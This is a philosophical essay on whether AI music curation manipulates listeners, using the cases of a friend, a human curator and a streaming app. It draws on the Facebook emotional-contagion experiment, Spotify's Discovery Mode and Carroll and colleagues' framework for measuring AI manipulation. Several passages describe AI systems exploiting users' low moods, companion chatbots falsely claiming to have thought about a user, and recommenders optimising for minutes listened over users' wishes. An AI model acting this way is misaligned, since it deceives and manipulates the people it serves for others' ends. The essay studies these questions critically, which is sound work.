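Graff distinguishes inducing a state of mind from exploiting one. The site induces Alice's insecurity if its photos cause it, and exploits her insecurity if it detects the feeling and shows the advert at that moment. A music app could do either. It could play songs that make Tom feel lonely because lonely people listen for longer, or it could detect that he is lonely at midnight and offer him one more playlist.

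Maya also acts when Tom is vulnerable. She sends the playlist because he is low and needs help, whereas someone exploiting him would choose the same moment because he resists less then. Timing alone therefore doesn't distinguish a kind act from a predatory one, whether a person or a machine chooses the time.

### Graff's theory of autonomy at risk

Graff thinks these methods can wrong people even if nobody intends to manipulate them. On his view, an influence is *pro tanto* wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. He compares this to negligence. If a building collapses on its tenants because the housing company neglected it, the company is at fault whatever it intended.

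Autonomy, as he understands it, requires at least that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit reasonably well with their wider commitments and plans. Alice, for example, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One concert doesn't harm that plan. But if the site detects that she feels insecure every evening and offers her another night out each time, she may never learn French, even if she had some good reason for each outing.

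The requirement about reasons is hard to use against AI curation in particular, because music gives listeners few reasons whoever picks it. The requirement about plans is more helpful. Say Tom means to write job applications in the evenings, and the app has found that he listens longest at nine o'clock, when he is most discouraged. If it offers him music every night at nine, it could disrupt his plan even if every song is good. Maya could disrupt it too, but she can ask what he is doing this evening. Graff accepts that a company can't be expected to know every user's plans, but he thinks the company can still predict that software which exploits moods so precisely, with no regard to whether the cause is important, will often interfere with them.

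Graff offers his examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the harm occurs, and he describes the findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. His theory also needs a threshold, since a sociable friend who asks Alice out every Friday also puts her French at risk. He says the influence has to be likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. An app that takes up one of Tom's evenings a month wouldn't qualify, but one that takes up most of his evenings might.

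### Swapping the tools

People use a version of each of the four methods, but software tends to use them together. We can test whether the objection is to the methods or to the AI by swapping the tools that the person and the AI use.

Priya works for the streaming service Tom uses and picks his songs by hand. She has everything the app has: years of plays and skips, an estimate of his mood for every hour of the day, and the results of trials on similar listeners. A dashboard shows her what he is doing now. When he skips a song, she changes the next one, and she saves her best choices for Sunday nights, when he is loneliest.

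In the other case, Tom's sister tells an AI system in three sentences that he lost his job, loves old soul records and hates being told to cheer up. The AI suggests an hour of music for her to pass on. It has no access to his listening history, and nobody tells it how he responds.

| Curator | What the curator has to go on | Adjusts as Tom listens? | What Tom could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | What a friend knows | No | Very little |
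| An app with all four methods | Years of records and trial results | Yes | Inferences he can't control, and the use of his low moments |
| Priya | The same records and results | Yes | The same things, and a stranger studying his habits |
| The AI with his sister's note | Three sentences | No | Very little |

If Priya took the app's place, all of Tom's complaints would remain. He may even have a new one, because many people would rather have software process their sad Sunday nights than have a stranger look at them. If the app lost its tools, most of the complaints would disappear, even though an AI would still pick the songs. So the worry seems to be about the tools. Premise 1 is false of an app that uses all four methods, but that is because Maya lacks the app's tools, not because she is human.

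Priya could not really find the correlations that Yeung describes without a computer, and she could not keep up with Tom's every skip for long. So in practice, an objection to these methods will mostly be an objection to AI systems, even if it isn't one in principle. The AI with the note is also not quite in a friend's position, because its designers presumably trained it on a great deal of other people's material. Those people may have a complaint if they never offered the material for this purpose, but that doesn't give Tom one.

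### Whether giving reasons would help

If these methods are a problem because they work around Tom's judgement, a designer might respond by having the app give him reasons. Spotify's Prompted Playlist already includes a line with each song explaining why it is there. But Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* that even influencing someone with good reasons can be *pro tanto* wrong.

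They define rational persuasion strictly. One person rationally persuades another if she gets him to adopt an attitude only by stating reasons for it, he adopts it because he recognises those reasons, and she intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that really count in favour of the attitude, so lies and threats don't qualify.

One of their examples is a politician who talks about jobs to conservative voters in a town hit by recession, and mentions his support for gay rights only to a different audience. Everything he says may be true, but he chooses what to say based on what will win votes, and so misleads each audience about where he stands. Online, a persuader can also choose the audience to suit the message. Mitchell and Douglas admit that the evidence that targeting works is mixed. In one study of the 2018 midterm elections in Texas, digital adverts had almost no effect on turnout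 overall, though adverts about abortion raised it by 1.86 percentage points among women in competitive districts.

The reasons an app gives could mislead in the same way. "You finished this singer's last three albums" may be true and a good reason to try a fourth. But perhaps the software chose the album because people who play it when they are miserable go on listening for hours. The line would then leave out what Tom would most want to know, and Priya could mislead him with the same line.

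Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies to Mitchell and Douglas by blaming the online environment. Someone who looks for diet advice online will find two camps, each with real studies behind it. He can't weigh the studies himself, so he may follow whichever camp he read first. On this view, an app could give an honest reason for every song and still steer Tom by what it shows him first, though that matters much less with songs than with diets.

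Mitchell and Douglas also think that a persuader can lack the standing to persuade. In their example, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, who is only an acquaintance, presses her with unasked-for arguments. Even if the arguments are excellent, it isn't Alice's place to make them, though it might be a close friend's. The same technique, used for the same purpose, can therefore be acceptable from one person and not from another.

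This is a counterexample to arguments for parity between any two influencers, so it is more promising for critics than anything about data. But it doesn't distinguish people from AI systems, because Alice is a person too. Maya may tell Tom that he has moped for long enough, but Priya probably shouldn't, and neither should an app unless he has asked it to.

### What a playlist from a friend expresses

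Maya's playlist is also a present. The third song was playing in the car on a holiday she took with Tom, and she has left out a band that reminds him of his old office. He can tell that somebody who knows him spent an evening thinking about him. An app could find the holiday song in his listening history from that August and put it third too, but it would not be remembering the holiday with him.

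Maya's present also gives Tom a reason to feel better, which songs rarely do. It shows him that a friend cares how he is, which is true and relevant to someone who feels alone. If the app picked the same songs from the same information, he would hear the same music without getting that reason. Part of Maya's technique therefore depends on who she is, so the agent does matter here.

The experiment with four instrumentals suggested that people care whether a person made the music they hear. But the composer was a stranger to them, so we can't infer much from the result about presents from friends.

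Losing what Maya's playlist expresses does not seem to wrong Tom, because he has no claim to a playlist from anyone. If Maya had sent nothing, he would have missed the same expression of friendship and had no complaint. The app's playlist is worth less to him in this respect, but worth more in another if it cheers him up more. It might be sad if Maya stopped making playlists because the app was better at it, but she could spend the evening having dinner with him instead.

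Replacing the person with an AI can wrong the listener when it involves a deception or a broken promise. If Maya has an AI pick the songs and lets Tom believe that she chose them herself, she deceives him about what she did for him, just as much as if she had copied a list from a magazine. If she tells him that she asked an AI for something to cheer him up, her present is smaller, but she hasn't deceived him.

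Software can also imitate a friend. Burtell and Woodside describe chatbots that companies sell as companions, and some people grow very attached to them. One Replika user described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". Burtell and Woodside imagine such a chatbot recommending a restaurant that has paid for the mention. A companion app might similarly tell Tom that it had been thinking about him all day and had found him a song. If he believed it, he would feel better for a reason that wasn't true. If manipulation is trickery, this would be manipulation, and so would the same message from a human pen-friend whom a record company had secretly hired to write it.

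Supermarket customers lose no expression of care when software takes over from the manager, because her choice of slow music never expressed any. What a playlist expresses is therefore a reason to prefer a human curator only in the case where that person's influence was innocent anyway.

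## What changes when one curator reaches millions

Premise 3 of the parity argument, that the AI's selection has the same reach as the person's, is false of a company that makes playlists for millions of people. An influence too weak to matter to Tom could still matter if the company used it on everyone, which is the worry behind Benn and Lazar's term "stochastic manipulation". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

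### One listener in a thousand

Suppose that on the evening of an election, a streaming service plays sleepy songs to 100 million people who mean to vote after dinner. The songs have a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping each of them at home. The expected number who stay at home is

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

If the songs affect each listener independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from this number, is

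√(100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316

The number of people the songs keep at home will almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000. So although the songs are unlikely to keep any one listener at home, the service can be nearly sure of keeping about 100,000 people there. If Maya sent the same songs to a thousand friends, she could expect to keep one at home.

It also matters who stays at home. If the listeners are split evenly between two parties, each party loses about 50,000 votes and the gap between them hardly changes. But suppose the service could tell from listening records which party people support, and sent the sleepy songs only to one party's 50 million supporters. Only 50,000 people would stay at home, but that party would lose all of their votes, which could decide a close election.

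Not every large total is so worrying. If the service kept 100 million people listening for a minute longer than they wanted, they would lose about 190 years between them. But nobody would lose more than a minute, and it isn't obvious that trivial losses to many people add up to a serious wrong. The election is different because the missing votes combine into one result that everyone has to live with. Benn and Lazar give a commercial example of the same thing. The badge that Amazon puts on some products may help each customer who follows it, but all those purchases together can put Amazon's competitors out of business.

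### Facebook's experiment on 689,003 people

The best-known test of a weak emotional influence on a very large number of people took place on Facebook in January 2012. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts. Facebook's News Feed already left out many posts because friends write more than anyone can read. For one week, the researchers also had it leave out some emotional posts.

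The researchers ran two experiments at once, one hiding posts with positive words and the other hiding posts with negative words. A post counted if it contained at least one word from the relevant list. Each time someone opened the feed, the software left out each such post with a probability of between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. People could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages. Each experiment had a control group, for whom the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

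Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote, which came to more than three million posts.

| Posts hidden | Positive words, per 10,000 written | Negative words, per 10,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Negative | 6 more | 7 fewer |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni's *In defense of Facebook* (2014) compares it to a treatment that makes American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. People also wrote roughly 3 per cent less when the software hid positive posts. A company that wants its users to post may care more about that drop than about any change in their moods.

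Yarkoni doubts that the users' feelings changed at all. Someone might decide not to post about a lovely day at the beach after reading that an acquaintance's father had died, even if the news didn't make them sadder. This explains quite well why people wrote more cheerfully when they saw less bad news. It explains less naturally why they wrote less cheerfully when they saw less good news, though perhaps people are reluctant to post cheerfully when few others do.

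An average drop of ten positive words in 10,000 also doesn't show whether everyone changed very slightly or a few people changed a lot. A commenter on Yarkoni's post asked what the experiment might have done to somebody contemplating suicide. Yarkoni replied that ordinary feeds already contain deaths and diagnoses, and that researchers should judge a risk by what is likely, not by the worst case imaginable. That is a reasonable way to approve a study of 100 people. But among 689,003 people, some very unlikely things will probably happen to somebody, although hiding posts at random might have caused some of them too.

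The researchers argued that small effects matter at this scale. They calculated that even the smallest one would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. They added that moods affect physical health, so the findings could matter for public health.

### What people objected to

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the study's ethics. The researchers had argued in their paper that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

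The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, then wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most cases. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the American rules that require this. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles behind those rules.

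Yarkoni defends the experiment with a version of the parity argument. Facebook has always selected what people see, and everyone else tries to influence us too, including mothers who want us to eat more broccoli and bosses who want us to stay later at work. He thinks what matters is whether an influence serves our interests. He also predicts that the outrage will stop companies from publishing the results of experiments on their users, but not from running them. The prediction is plausible, but it also supports the critics, because if a company can run thousands of experiments on the public and decide which ones the public hears about, people have good reason to worry about more than this one.

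Many people who objected seem to have had this wider worry. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) examined 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. Some commenters disliked the idea of Facebook running any experiment at all. Others were upset by what this one suggested about the company's power to manipulate people. One pointed out that the experiment had happened two years earlier and wondered what the company was doing now. Users could not find out whether Facebook had changed their own feeds. Other commenters thought the experiment was no big deal, and people who comment on news articles may not be typical of Facebook's users.

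*Untangling research and practice* likewise argues that people were upset because of a growing discomfort with big data, which the dispute over consent and review boards missed. This would explain why the small size of the effects did so little to reassure them. Ten words in 10,000 is a negligible harm, but the experiment still showed that a company could adjust what hundreds of thousands of people saw, measure how they responded, and tell nobody for two years.

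### Power over populations

Benn and Lazar defend a similar view of online influence in general. They separate individuals' complaints about how they are treated from objections to how a practice distributes power, knowledge and money. They think most individuals have only a weak complaint of manipulation, and that the more serious objection is that online influence lets a few people steer whole populations without having been given the right to do so.

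In the election example, Tom might ignore the sleepy songs and vote, but he would still have to live under a government elected partly because of them. Saying that he could easily resist the songs doesn't answer his complaint. Saying that he accepted the app's terms of service doesn't answer it either, because the result also affects people who have never used the app.

Benn and Lazar also object that only the companies know how well their influence works. They compare this to a contaminant in the water supply that only one private company can test for, when the company won't share its results. Statistics gives this comparison some support. Suppose 10 per cent of the listeners would have failed to vote anyway, and the sleepy songs raise this to 10.1 per cent. By a common rule of thumb, a researcher who wanted a good chance of detecting the difference would need about

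16 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.001² = 1,440,000

people who heard the songs, and as many who didn't. A big streaming service could run this test in an evening, but very few others could run it at all.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, raises a related worry about AI systems that persuade people with arguments. McKenna reads the evidence as showing that these systems are roughly as persuasive as people. The later experiments in which AI beat elite debaters suggest that this estimate was too low, but the worry doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive than people. AI can produce enormous numbers of arguments within minutes, and only a handful of companies have the resources to build the most capable systems. Those companies could therefore come to dominate the arguments the public hears. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well, because they would still decide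 how well each side was represented.

If this is right, AI could make a moral difference even if it is no better at influencing people than Maya is. Suppose she takes two hours over a playlist. Making one for each of 100 million people would take her and others like her 200 million hours, or a year's work for about 100,000 full-time curators, while software can do it with little human labor.

The worry about arguments only partly applies to music. Someone who hears only one side of a debate on taxes is poorly placed to decide about taxes, but Tom doesn't need a balanced selection of songs to decide anything. Musicians have more to lose than listeners. If a service plays a billion songs a day and moves one play in a thousand from small labels to a favoured record company, the small labels lose a million plays a day without any listener noticing.

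It is not clear who should control this power. Benn and Lazar think the natural remedy is an authority strong enough to hold the companies to common rules, but that such an authority would also need a great deal of power. They don't want to leave this power with the companies or give it to governments, which already have plenty of power over their citizens. They end by asking how people could govern these systems for themselves, and don't claim to have an answer.

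### Whether radio was any different

People also chose the music for radio stations that reached millions, and for Muzak, which reached millions too and which most listeners couldn't turn off. A national station could have played sleepy songs on the night of an election. So perhaps scale separates broadcasters from friends rather than AI from people. On this view, the app's human counterpart is the head of music at a big radio station, and premise 3 is true after all when we compare the two.

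Reach alone doesn't seem to make an AI curator morally different from a human one. Benn and Lazar object to unaccountable power, and their objection would apply equally to an unaccountable broadcaster. But a broadcaster's head of music has to play the same songs to everyone who tunes in. She can make a playlist that suits one friend, but she can't do that for millions of people at once, as the app can.

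This matters partly because it lets the app choose whom to affect. It could send one party's supporters to sleep and leave the other's awake, which the head of music could do only roughly, by picking a station that one side prefers.

Radio is also easier to scrutinise because everyone can hear the same broadcast. If a station plays nothing but lullabies on election night, a journalist can record it and ask why. Tom can hear only his own playlist. If his is sleepy and a colleague's is lively, the reason may be political, or it may be that Tom always plays quiet music at that hour. Comparing playlists won't tell them which. Benn and Lazar make the same point about adverts, which people might resist if they knew the company was selling the same product to someone else in a quite different way. They also think that people who no longer see the same things find it harder to act together against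 the companies that choose for them.

A service that hired 100,000 curators could do what the app does and fit music to every listener. But to influence the election, it would have to tell a great many of them which listeners to make sleepy. Some would refuse, and at least one would probably tell a newspaper, whereas a service that used software might need only a few engineers to go along with the plan.

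A human broadcaster has to act in public, and a human workforce would need thousands of accomplices to abuse its influence. Software that fits music to each listener can avoid both obstacles. This is probably the best reason to think that AI makes a moral difference at scale. It is a reason to worry about abuse, though it doesn't show that any particular playlist is abusive.

A defender of the app could reply that fitting playlists to individuals takes power away from curators. The head of music imposes her taste on the whole country, whereas the app lets Tom have soul and his neighbour have opera. This is a real advantage, and it probably gives listeners more say over which songs they hear. But the company still decides what the software is designed to increase. If the company gives more weight to minutes listened and less to reported calm, every playlist can change overnight, each in a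 slightly different way.

It is easy to exaggerate how much music listeners used to share, because they had many stations to choose from and have long played their own records at home. They can also still send one another playlists. But a song that everybody has heard gives strangers something to talk about. A critic can also tell a station's listeners that its music has become dreary, which no critic could do for each of 100 million playlists.

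### Whether a big service can care

*Care and Scale* is based on the several years the anthropologist Nick Seaver spent among people who build music recommenders. They resented the idea that only human curators care about music, since many of them had gone into the work because they loved music. They also thought human curation could never serve enough people.

Nick Seaver tried a small company in Brooklyn called The Yams, which made playlists by hand and dealt with customers by text message. Demand overwhelmed it in its first week. When his playlist finally arrived, it had twenty songs, a friendly 250-word note and the title "To Nick, from David", though he and David had never met. A few years later, the company had stopped making playlists. By the time Seaver published his study, Spotify had more than 356 million users.

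Brian Whitman co-founded The Echo Nest, a recommendation company that Spotify bought in 2014. He argued that a service could have both care and scale, and drew them as separate axes on a graph. By care he meant mainly that people who knew about music checked what the software produced. A woman Seaver calls Ellie, who described herself as a "data gardener", did this sort of work at a company he calls Whisper. Her team looked for sudden jumps in artists' popularity scores, which might be mistakes, and tested new recommendation software on various artists to see whether the results made sense. When Ellie corrected an error, the recommendations could improve for every listener at once.

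Seaver's study makes the contrast between a human and an AI curator look too simple, because people like Ellie are part of the system that picks Tom's songs. (Seaver did his research before listeners could type requests to a language model, and software may now do some of Ellie's checking.) But Ellie looks after data. She would notice a nursery rhyme in a heavy metal playlist but, unlike Maya, she wouldn't notice that Tom had stopped seeing his friends.

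This kind of care also leaves out people other than listeners. Critics say streaming damages musicians' livelihoods, and Seaver points out that cleaner data doesn't address that harm. He reports that some companies give care and growth to separate teams, and that the care teams usually lose when the two conflict. Even a company where the care teams always won would not satisfy Benn and Lazar, because people can exercise power considerately without having a right to it.

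### Whether listening becomes narrower

Whitman scorned collaborative filtering, the oldest and most popular method of recommending music by computer. It compares listening histories to find people with similar tastes, and recommends to each what the others have played. It therefore can't recommend a song that nobody has played yet, and Whitman complained that it neglected new and obscure music. Chan and colleagues' finding about narrow recommendations is consistent with that complaint.

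These are reasons to expect recommendations to narrow what people hear, but they don't show how much this happens on a real service or whether radio was any better. An app that recommended only 300 songs would offer less variety than a good record shop but more than a radio station that plays the same 30 songs all week.

The range of music each person hears can grow while the range that everyone hears between them shrinks. Suppose ten people each listen to five little-known artists, and no two of them share an artist. Together they hear 50. A recommender then introduces all ten people to the same five stars, and each person stops listening to two of their original artists to make time. Each person now hears eight artists instead of five, but together they hear only 35: the 30 little-known artists that remain and the five stars.

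All ten listeners could truthfully tell a researcher that the app had broadened their taste. But 20 artists had lost their only listener, and someone would have to see all ten listening histories to know that.

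## Whose purposes the playlist serves, and whether an AI can intend

Premise 2 of the parity argument is that the AI's selection serves the same purpose as the person's. That could be a claim about whose ends the music serves, or about what somebody intended in choosing it. A busker who plays only for coins may give Tom the lift he needed, so the music serves his ends although nobody intended it to. Maya may intend to cheer him up and pick a song that makes him cry. So if Tom minds that his app serves somebody else's interests, settling the philosophical dispute over whether software can intend anything won't reassure him.

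### The listener's ends and the influencer's

Maya and Tom both want Tom to feel better. The manager wants to sell more, while her customers want groceries and perhaps a pleasant fifteen minutes. Their aims overlap if slow music makes the shop nicer to be in, and conflict if it keeps a customer there so long that she misses her bus.

Someone who influences another person can have purposes of her own without wronging him. A piano teacher wants her fee as well as her pupil's progress, and the pupil has no complaint if she earns the fee by helping him improve, though he would if she taught him slowly to keep him paying. A streaming service is in much the same position. Liz Pelly, a journalist who wrote *Mood Machine*, a book about Spotify, told the Californian public broadcaster KQED that personalised recommendations exist partly to satisfy listeners and partly to keep them subscribed.

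The same feature often both serves listeners and keeps them using the app. In *When Music Becomes Data*, from Duke University's Sanford School, Pelly says she found the phrase "reduce friction and cognitive work" while researching how Spotify thinks about its users, and she takes it to mean "think less". But after a bad day Tom may well want to think less about what to play, and an app that spares him the effort serves him even as it keeps him using it.

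We can judge a mixed case by what the curator does when the two purposes require different songs. A good teacher eventually tells her pupil that he no longer needs her. An app that served Tom first would likewise stop playing when he wanted to sleep, even if one more song would have kept him listening.

This test requires finding out what Tom wants. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people about their wider preferences, such as how much time they would like to spend on the service next month. Platforms could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform has a conflict of interest, since some users would ask to spend less time on it. Later approval is also weak evidence of what people want if the platform's influence produced it.

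Influence can be wrong even when it aims at the listener's own ends. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that influence with a good aim, such as someone's emotional well-being, may still use manipulative means. If Maya cheered Tom up by inventing a job offer, she would be pursuing his ends but also manipulating him.

### One system, two objectives

Suppose Tom asks his app for something calming before bed. For each of three records, the app predicts how much calmer he will report feeling, on a ten-point scale, and how long he will keep listening.

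| Record | Predicted rise in calm (points) | Predicted listening (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow piano piece | 2.0 | 15 |
| Old soul record | 1.5 | 40 |
| This summer's hit | 0.2 | 55 |

The software picks the piano piece if its objective is reported calm, and Tom switches off at a quarter past eleven. If the objective is minutes listened, it picks the hit, and he is still up at five to twelve. The software makes the same predictions in both cases but ranks the tracks differently, as with the weights in LUCID's software.

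A company that cares about both could combine them:

score = rise in calm + m × minutes

Here m is how many points of calm the company would give up for one more minute of listening. The piano piece and the soul record score the same when 2.0 + 15m = 1.5 + 40m, which gives m = 0.02. The soul record and the hit score the same when 1.5 + 40m = 0.2 + 55m, which gives m ≈ 0.087. So the software picks the piano piece if m is below 0.02, the hit if m is above 0.087, and the soul record in between. At m = 0.05, for example, the piano piece scores 2.75, the soul record 3.5 and the hit 2.95.

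The soul record is the awkward case. It calms Tom more than silence would, and he would probably say that he liked it. But it was chosen for the company's sake, and it leaves him half a point less calm and with 25 minutes less sleep than the piano piece would. He can't tell this by listening, because he never hears the piano piece.

Pelly also distinguishes between music people like and music they are unlikely to skip. Some musicians told her that only their softer songs, the ones that worked as background music, did well on streaming playlists.

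### Commercial aims behind real playlists

Streaming companies don't usually publish how they weigh their own interests against listeners', but there is evidence that two commercial aims affect which songs people hear.

One is to use cheaper music. In December 2024, Pelly reported in Harper's Magazine on what Spotify called Perfect Fit Content. She told KQED that production companies commission musicians to record background music, which appears on Spotify under invented artists' names. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) summarises her findings that Spotify pays lower royalties on these tracks, which improves its profit margins, and that the tracks are common on ambient, jazz and lo-fi hip-hop playlists. Pelly also told KQED that senior staff pointed playlist editors to the tracks and encouraged the editors to add them.

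Spotify denied an earlier version of the story in 2017. According to The Independent's *Spotify denies creating 'fake artists' for its playlists*, a spokesperson called it "categorically untrue" that the company had created fake artists and said it paid royalties on everything in its playlists. Both statements could be true even if Pelly is right, because she reports that outside companies make the music and that Spotify pays royalties on it at a lower rate.

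GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports Spotify's later reply that it puts listeners' satisfaction first, that people want background music, and that such music is a "very small portion" of what is available on the service. The last point is weak, since a tiny share of an enormous catalogue could still fill most of a sleep playlist. The point about demand is stronger. KQED reports that Spotify's research in 2012 found that many users wanted to choose a mood, press play and leave the music on. If a cheap piano track helps Tom sleep as well as an expensive one, the saving does him no harm, and the musicians whose records the track replaces have a stronger complaint than he does.

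The other aim is to sell promotion. Under Discovery Mode, labels and artists choose songs they want Spotify to recommend more often, and accept lower royalties in return. According to the music distributor's help page *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ*, Spotify takes 30 per cent of the recording royalties from those songs when people hear them in certain personalised playlists. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Mood Mixes as one of these, the sort of playlist Tom might choose when he feels low.

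Suppose one record would calm Tom by 2.0 points and another by 1.9, and the second record's label has signed up to have it boosted. Even a small boost could put the second record first. Tom would lose a tenth of a point, and the company would take £30 of every £100 the label earned from such plays.

Spotify (2021) defended the programme in a letter to two members of Congress. It said that enrolling a song makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee one, that the company promotes a song less if many listeners skip it, and that the vast majority of streams are unaffected. It also argued that artists without a marketing budget can afford this promotion because they pay nothing in advance. The safeguards and the benefit to artists are real, but Spotify did not say how large the boost is, and a song that listeners don't skip can still fail to calm them.

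In *Genevieve Capolongo v. Spotify* (2025), a subscriber alleged that Discovery Mode is a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying for airplay. In a statement carried by Rolling Stone India, Spotify called the suit "nonsense" and said that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect playlists made by Spotify's editors, and that the company discloses the programme in the app and on its website. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit* reports that a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration on 30 April 2026 and dismissed the class action claims, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

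None of this is unique to software. Capolongo's complaint traces payola through radio DJs to vaudeville, and Pelly's account of cheap background music is largely about pressure on human editors. A DJ who takes money to play a record puts someone else's ends before his listeners', and so does an app that plays one for the same reason. So commercial aims make premise 2 false when we compare the app with Maya, but not when we compare it with a bribed DJ.

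### Whether an objective is an intention

An objective does some of what an intention does. The manager intends customers to stay longer, so she picks music she thinks will keep them, and she would change it if she found it drove them out. Software whose objective is longer visits also selects music that lengthens them and drops music that doesn't. Carroll and colleagues mention a proposal to identify agents in roughly this way, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. "Because the objective was minutes listened" is a good explanation of why Tom got the hit and not the piano piece.

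A person can also reconsider an intention. If the manager learns that the music made a customer miss the last bus, she can decide that a few extra sales weren't worth it. The software would carry on unless lost customers shortened the average visit or somebody changed the objective. Her intention also shows what she thinks of her customers, whereas an objective by itself doesn't show what anybody thinks of them.

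The objective may not match what its makers intended. Tomasi and colleagues wanted satisfied listeners but had their software count finished songs. Software follows the objective it is given, which only roughly captures what its makers want.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of AI manipulation, but they do discuss how researchers might measure incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

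A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The system has an incentive to change Tom's mood if a path runs from the songs it picks, through his mood, to its reward. For example, a sad song might make him lonely, and loneliness might keep him listening. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may never learn it.

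Engineers can also leave such a path out of the model they train the system on, so that the system doesn't learn to act on the incentive. Spotify's published software does something similar, apparently by accident. Its simulated listener's responses didn't depend on earlier songs, so the software could not learn to put Tom in a mood that would make him finish later ones.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for its safety. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more exact test based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

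By this test, when Tom's app plays the hit to increase minutes listened, it intends to keep him listening until five to twelve. It could have played two other records, it measures minutes, it predicted 55 of them, and more minutes raise its score. It doesn't intend to make him tired the next day, because it has no measure of tiredness. Both results seem right, but the test also implies that software can intend fewer things if its makers have it measure less. A company that never measured loneliness could then avoid the charge of intending to make people lonely.

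Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They may not know how it makes decisions, how its makers trained it, or even that it is there. Carroll and colleagues can't say in general which kind of ignorance matters, but they argue that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. The claim about coercion is hard to accept, because a customer who has read about the effects of musical tempo and dislikes the slow music is neither deceived nor coerced, since nobody is threatening her.

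One proposal is to judge harm by whether the person would have been better off overall without the influence. But the answer depends on what would have happened instead. The soul record does Tom good compared with silence, but harm compared with the piano piece. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers can't choose such a baseline without judging which changes in people are good.

Here is how the original curators compare, with the app's objective set to reported mood:

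| Curator | Incentive | Intends the effect? | Covert? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | A happier friend | Yes | No | None expected |
| Tom's app | Higher mood ratings | Yes, on Ashton's test | The aim is open, the method isn't | None expected |
| The manager | More sales | Yes | Mostly | Small |
| The supermarket's software | Longer visits | Yes, on Ashton's test | Mostly | Small, or larger if it works better |

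Each AI is similar to the person it replaced, which supports premise 2 for these cases. But if the company changed the app's objective to maximizing minutes listened, the app would be more like the supermarket's software, even if the playlist kept its label.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't require anyone to intend to manipulate. He used to call manipulation a kind of carelessness, but now prefers "indifference" because many manipulators plan carefully. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) sets two conditions for manipulation. The influence must be aimed at some effect, and the choice of method must not be explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. We can apply these conditions to software by asking what its function is. If a "watch next video" button functions to keep people watching, and not to show them any reason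 to watch, it counts as manipulative whether or not the software has intentions.

One of Klenk's examples resembles the supermarket case. A website owner has software test several versions of a page and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The winning version might make a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel. The owner never planned to trap anyone, but Klenk thinks we can still say she acts manipulatively, because she didn't care how the page worked. The supermarket manager who lets software keep whatever music works is in the same position. On this account, the manager was already manipulative when she picked the slow music herself, so she is no better or worse for using software.

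But Maya is manipulative on this account too. Klenk suggests comparing what an influencer did with what she would have done if she had wanted to reveal reasons. Maya would presumably have sent Tom a list of firms that were hiring instead of soul music. Klenk sees a risk that all generative AI systems will turn out to be manipulative. The account is too broad for music in the same way as a ban on all non-rational influence.

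Klenk admits that his account needs to specify more exactly what manipulators are indifferent to. For music, it may be better to focus on indifference to what the listener wants than on indifference to reasons. Maya cares whether Tom wants to feel better, while the manager doesn't care whether her customers want to stay. Since software can't care about anything, we would have to judge it by its function. An app designed to calm people who ask for calm wouldn't count as manipulative, but one designed to keep them listening whatever they want would. This is no longer Klenk's view, but it gives more plausible results for music, and it makes the answer depend on whose purposes the playlist serves.

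### If only the people behind the software can intend

One objection is that only the people who build or use software have intentions, not the software itself. Klenk notes that most people think of AI this way. On this view, the manager intends longer visits in both versions of the shop case, and the software is her tool, like the loudspeakers.

Tom's case is slightly different because Maya intended to cheer him up in particular, while the app's makers have never heard of him and intended to cheer up whoever chose the playlist. That doesn't make their intention worse, just as a cookery writer does nothing wrong by not knowing who will eat the soup. At a large company, though, the intention may be hard to identify, because an engineer who wants people to sleep better and an executive who wants lower royalties may both be responsible for the same playlist.

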